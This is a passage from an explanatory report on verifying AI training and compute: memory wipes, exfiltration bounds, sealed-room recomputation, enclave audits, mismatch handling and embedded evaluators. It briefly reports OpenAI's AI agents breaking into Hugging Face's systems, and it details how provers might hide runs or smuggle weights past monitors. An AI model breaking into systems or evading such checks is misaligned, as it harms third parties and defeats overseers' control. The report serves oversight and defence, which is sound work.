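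A *memory wipe* goes further and overwrites everything between jobs. A secret training run then loses its progress unless the prover has saved it elsewhere. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a post for the company Amodo Design, describes the procedure:

1. The verifier sends a random starting number.
2. The prover's machine uses it to calculate a huge set of numbers and fills its memory with them. Most of the numbers are hashes of earlier ones.
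3. The verifier asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer.

If the prover has thrown away a number to make room for something else, it has to recalculate that number. In the tests, this took at least 65,536 hashes, and the server's main processor could compute only about 40,900 in a millisecond. The verifier could also send all the random data itself, but filling the roughly 500 terabytes in a rack of machines would take nearly three hours over a fast connection.

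The machines in a cluster have to be wiped at the same time, because otherwise the prover could move data from one to another. samdorey estimates from tests on an H200 server that wiping a server with newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours with its 15 terabytes of disk storage included. Less than a gigabyte should remain unwiped, to hold the software that performs the wipe. Network switches also have memory, and nobody has worked out how to wipe it yet.

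A wipe cannot control what the machines load afterwards, so if a copy of the hidden model survives in another building, the prover can reload it over the network. samdorey therefore treats wipes as a supplement to network taps and recomputation.

### Limiting what leaves the cluster

A verifier may not need to find a hidden job if it can stop the results from leaving. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, written for a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes routing all of a cluster's traffic through a device the verifier owns. The device records commitments to the encrypted traffic. Occasionally, the verifier picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would probably have produced it.

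The better the computation predicts an output, the less room there is for a hidden message. The usual measure of this room, in bits, is:

```
unexplained information = −log2(probability that the computation gives to the actual output)
```

A token with a predicted probability of 50% counts as one bit of unexplained information, and a token with a probability of 99% counts as about 0.015 bits. If a cluster sends out a billion tokens a day, all with a probability of 99%, they carry at most about 1.8 megabytes of unexplained information a day. At that rate, smuggling out the 810 gigabytes of Llama's weights would take more than 1,200 years. If every token had a probability of 50%, it would take about 18 years.

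The permitted computation could run on the prover's computer in an enclosure that the verifier controls, or on the verifier's computer in an enclosure that the prover controls. A zero-knowledge proof could replace both arrangements but would be much slower with current methods. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no results, so the predicted probabilities in this example are illustrative.

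Even a very tight limit on outgoing data cannot stop short messages. The weights of a secret model are large, but the useful result of a secret experiment, such as which of two training methods worked better, may fit in a few sentences. To prevent hidden research as well as hidden models, a verifier would still have to find the secret computing job.

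## Running the audit and handling a mismatch

Recomputing a segment requires loading the prover's weights, data and code. A prover with valuable secrets will not send these files to an outsider, so the verifier has to examine them where they are. The verifier can send people, or the two sides can agree on machines that read the files and release only a short answer.

### Reviewing records on site

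The simplest arrangement is a guarded room at the prover's premises, where inspectors read logs and source code on the prover's computers and cannot take copies away. OpenAI has adopted something similar for outside safety researchers. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment and sets rules on disputes, conversations with employees and publication.

People read slowly, though. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had six days on site in total. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

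Inspectors also remember what they read. AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. On-site review therefore suits an auditor the prover has chosen, but not a rival state's inspectors, who would learn too much from it.

### Machines that check each other

Cankaya's working draft replaces the inspectors with at least three small clusters in a sealed room inside the prover's data centre. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust a different one. The clusters' hardware and software should come from different suppliers, so that a single flaw doesn't affect them all. Every cluster receives the same inputs, and nothing leaves the room until their outputs agree.

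Optical fibres connect the room to the outside. As in the secure gateway, splitters give both sides a copy of every message, and a device belonging to the prover evens out the timing of outgoing answers. The room also has a *data diode*, which lets light through in only one direction. The splitters and diodes contain no programmable electronics, so both sides can inspect them.

Repeating AI calculations takes fast chips, which are too complex for anyone to vet fully. Each party therefore adds a small, simple computer of its own. This computer gives the fast chips the inputs to a calculation but not the output that the prover claimed. Tampered chips therefore can't copy that output and can only match it by doing the calculation.

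Arms-control researchers have built simpler devices of this kind. One of them, CIVET, runs software that both sides developed on simple hardware to analyse radiation from a nuclear warhead, and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail. But Cankaya notes that three decades of work have produced no complex electronic device that both sides trust, so he prefers several machines with different owners to a single shared one.

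### From challenge to disclosure

Cankaya traces a customer's request to a finished model through the whole system:

1. Network taps hash the traffic entering and leaving the monitored servers. Both sides store the hashes. The prover also keeps the data and a *manifest*, a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.
2. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends them into the room through a data diode.
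3. The prover supplies the matching data, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the calculation, such as the chip model, software versions and batch size.
4. Each cluster reassembles the files and checks them against the hashes and the manifest.
5. Each cluster repeats the calculation.
6. Screening software then looks for violations, such as a model that is not on the permitted list.
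7. The clusters compare their verdicts.
8. If they agree, the room releases the result to both sides. When everything is in order, the result can consist of nothing more than the challenged hashes. Otherwise it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The check can also end early. If the prover cannot supply data that match a hash, the check fails outright. If the repeated calculation gives a different output, the cause may be false settings, a technical problem or a false claim, so an investigation follows. If the clusters disagree with one another, nothing leaves the room and an investigation also follows. The verifier's cluster could disagree on purpose to leak one bit of information, so the parties need to agree on how many disagreements they will tolerate.

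The verifier can repeat the screening years later with better software. A cheater therefore has to deceive tests that don't exist yet.

The system is harder to apply to training than to customer requests. The taps would have to surround the whole training cluster or sample the gradients and checkpoints that move inside it. The room would also need many more chips. Repeating 460 segments of Meta's run takes about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 4.2 million if three clusters each repeat all of them. Finishing all three repetitions within a year would take nearly 500 H100s, about 3% as many as Meta used for training. That is within Cankaya's limit of 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware but above his preferred 1%, and the estimate leaves out the taps, the guards and the room itself. Nobody has built the system, so these figures are targets and estimates.

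### A test inside an enclave

If both sides trust a chip maker, one machine with a trusted execution environment can replace the three clusters. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, built by a team at the University of Cambridge, for testing finished models. The prototype protects the developer's weights and also the auditor's test questions, since a developer who knew the questions could train its model to answer them.

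The protected environment, or *enclave*, first sends an attestation of its software and an encryption key. After checking the attestation, the developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test. The enclave runs the test, releases one overall score, and signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log. Customers can later ask for an attestation that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

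Schnabl and colleagues ran the prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| AI chip without enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

Using the enclave cost roughly twice as much as using an ordinary processor without one, and about 48 times as much as using the AI chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of the ordinary processor without an enclave. The model in the enclave also scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% on the AI chip, because it was compressed and could handle less text at once. Schnabl and colleagues think AI chips with confidential computing could reduce the extra cost to about five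 times, but they have not tested this.

The prototype does not examine training records. In principle, an enclave could also repeat a training segment, but Jin and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that this would be very slow on ordinary processors.

### Innocent causes of a mismatch

When a repeated segment gives a different result, the prover may have cheated, but there are many other possible causes.

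| Innocent cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Fault in the verifier's machine | A repetition on another machine matches the prover's result |
| Wrong settings in the record | The result matches after a correction that other records from the time support |
| Ordinary rounding | The differences are within the agreed limits and have no consistent direction |
| Fault in the prover's hardware | One operation is wrong, and the steps after it match |
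| Damaged or mislabelled file | A backup matches the committed hash |
| Error in the checking software | The same mismatch appears in a test run known to be honest |

Baker and colleagues consider hardware errors very rare, citing studies from 2011 and 2015 that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At that rate, Meta's chips would together have had less than one error in 54 days, yet Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption. The two figures cover different kinds of fault, but Meta's experience seems a better guide to a modern training cluster.

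The verifier cannot excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, but Cankaya warns that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. He cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to show the danger of acting on ambiguous technical evidence. His draft calls for an agreed procedure that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but leaves the design of that procedure to others.

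Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to an ambiguous finding. Combining them with the methods for repeating and narrowing down a calculation gives the following order, which starts with the tests that reveal least:

| Step | What the verifier does | What the prover has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat | Runs the segment again on different machines | Nothing new |
| 2. Ask | Requests an explanation by a fixed date | Logs of restarts, software changes and replaced chips |
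| 3. Narrow down | Finds the first step and operation that differ | Hashes, then the inputs to that operation |
| 4. Widen | Checks more segments, chips or sites | The records for them, inside the secured room |
| 5. Open up | Lets people read the records, starting with the prover's own staff | More detailed test results and, as a last resort, code |
| 6. Pause | Demands that some or all clusters stop | Proof that they have stopped |

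The prover should commit to its explanation in step 2 before it learns where the difference is. Otherwise, it could invent an explanation to fit. For such questions, Baker and colleagues suggest a standing commission of experts from both sides, as in arms control. They reserve the pause for extreme cases because it is so expensive.

### A segment that does not match

Suppose the verifier checks segment 6,000 of 10,000 in a run like Meta's, which covers steps 689,886 to 690,000. Training was deterministic, so the hashes should match exactly, but the verifier's result differs from the closing checkpoint. A second cluster, with different hardware, gets the same result as the first, so a fault in the verifier's machines is unlikely. The prover reports no restart or change of settings.

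The run record contains a hash for every step. The first 45 steps match, and step 689,931 does not. Because the verifier challenged the segment as soon as it ended, the prover still has the weights and optimiser state from after that step. The verifier loads them and repeats the remaining 69 steps, which all match, so whatever went wrong happened in step 689,931 alone.

The batch for that step matches the committed data. The hashes of intermediate results first differ in layer 57 of one of the 128 copies of the model. Eight chips shared that layer's arithmetic, so the verifier tests all eight at full load, and one returns wrong results. The verifier then checks that chip's work in 20 other steps, finds no sign that anyone exploited the fault, and records a hardware error. The prover replaces the chip.

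If the batch had contained examples from outside the committed data set, a faulty chip would not have explained them. If all the intermediate results and gradients had matched but thousands of weights had changed after the update, someone might have edited the weights directly. The prover would then have had to produce the code and access logs for that moment.

If the verifier had challenged the segment a month later, the state after the faulty step would probably have been gone. The prover could not have recreated it, because repeating the step on a healthy chip gives the correct result. An honest prover might then have been unable to show what had happened. This is a good reason to make some surprise checks during the run and to save the full state whenever a self-test fails.

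### When a finding becomes an accusation

A mismatch should become an accusation only after independent machines have confirmed it and the prover's explanation has failed a test. Missing records are different, because failing to keep them is a violation in itself.

A count of mismatches is hard to interpret without knowing how often unnoticed faults occur. If they are as common as the faults Meta noticed, a 70-day run contains about eight, and a sample of 460 segments has a 30% chance of including at least one. Four or more mismatches would then be very suspicious, because chance would produce them in only about one sample in 2,000. But if Peigné and colleagues' estimate of 100 to 1,000 faults is right, an honest prover would have about 5 to 44 mismatches in the same sample, assuming each fault falls at random and changes the weights. The parties therefore need to measure the fault rate on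 the actual cluster before they agree on a limit for mismatches.

A prover might also commit many small violations, each of which it can explain away. To deter this, Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings with partial penalties, or with penalties applied with some probability.

### Six layers of evidence

A verifier can be more confident in a finding if unrelated kinds of evidence support it. In a RAND working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors outside the chips, such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

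The chips' own features show in the most detail what the chips do, but taps and sensors work with existing hardware. Interviews can reveal contradictions, unless the staff lie well. Intelligence agencies can work without the prover's consent, but outsiders may find it hard to confirm the agencies' reports.

If three independent layers each miss a violation half the time, all three miss it only one time in eight. The calculation fails if one weakness affects several layers, for example if the same company makes the chips and the network cards.

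Baker and colleagues think attackers could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve the remaining problems, so the layers that rely on people are the most readily available. To protect whistleblowers, they suggest that all relevant employees visit the verifier for the same length of time, so nobody stands out. Both sides would agree beforehand on what employees may reveal. Rewards would go only to people whose claims the verifier can confirm independently.

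This evidence can be fragile. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, employees who fear dismissal are less likely to speak openly.

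### Which checks suit which parties

The best combination depends on how much the parties distrust each other. With the numbers of segments below, the hired auditor has a 99% chance of finding fraud that affects 10% of segments, and the regulator has the same chance of finding fraud that affects 1%.

| Setting | Evidence | Trusted parties | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company and hired auditor | Logs, interviews, on-site review; 44 recomputed segments | The company's record-keepers; the chip maker | Staff time and about 0.4% of the run's computing | Mostly usable now, if the run is repeatable |
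| Company and regulator | Committed specification, outside timestamps, attestation, chip register; 460 recomputed segments | The chip maker; whoever keeps the timestamps | About 4.6% of the run's computing, plus the slowdown from deterministic software | Parts exist, but nobody has combined them for a frontier run |
| Rival states | Network taps, secured room, memory wipes, inspections, whistleblowers, intelligence | Each side's own machines and inspectors; no shared chip | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the hardware cost, ideally under 1% | Designs, simulations and small tests |

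A regulator could start with the hired auditor's checks and add commitments and timestamps, which need no new hardware. Rival states cannot do the same, because their most important checks depend on equipment that does not exist yet.

### What outsiders can demand now

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the bodies considered here. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act allow it to request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. The documentation must describe the training process, the data and the compute used, so these powers extend beyond the finished model, but the Act does not specifically mention checkpoints or recomputation. A provider that refuses could face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,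 whichever is higher.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. It encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted by CNBC). The auditor's access to training records depends on its agreement with the company.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late, because a model can already cause harm while the company uses it internally. Apollo is itself an evaluator and gains from wider access, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument, since the problem arose well before the usual pre-release tests.

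In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish sensitive information about compute and training, so it gives evaluators deep access instead. This access appears to include training records, although the company can end it. METR will publish its results.

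OpenAI made agreements with four organisations in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

| Evaluator | Access to training |
|---|---|
| METR | Checkpoints, samples of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Apollo Research | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training |
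| Goodfire | Monitoring and analysis of training runs |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests after the main training stage |

Apollo Research's team of six will stay for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and Mowshowitz concludes that these agreements fall short of it. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such assessments exist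 yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The evaluators mainly study how models behave and whether the safeguards work, which is valuable but different from confirming a compute total or ruling out an undeclared run. With similar access, an auditor could do much of this verification by comparing job logs with checkpoints. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific claims by the developer. A run specification with a compute ceiling would give them precise claims to test.

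### Cost, secrecy and surveillance

Sampling partly addresses any objection from developers about cost, because the number of checks depends mainly on the share of false records the verifier wants to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the cluster. Even the slow enclave in *Attestable Audits* costs less than six dollars per 100,000 tokens. Recomputing large training segments costs much more, and someone also has to pay the staff. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine, according to Tom's Guide.

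Secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because the facts that help an outsider judge a risk may also be trade secrets. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may explain how these limits affect its conclusions. Reuters reports that Anthropic lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones.

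A machine that releases only a pass or a fail would protect secrets better than an editor. But the dispute would then be about the program that decides what counts as a pass, which outsiders would also have to examine.

Verification could also be used for surveillance. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit it to workloads that use thousands of AI chips for months, because a lower threshold would soon affect ordinary people's computers. By their calculation, 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s. They would also require several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that one government could not use the system to switch off a rival's data centres. They advise against research on lie detection for interviews because governments could easily abuse it.

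Training data and customers' messages may contain medical or other personal information, which raises a separate privacy problem. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting such data, storing it in the owner's country and, if checks find nothing wrong, deleting it after perhaps a few days. Early deletion protects the people in the data, but it prevents the verifier from re-examining old records with better software, which Cankaya wants to do.
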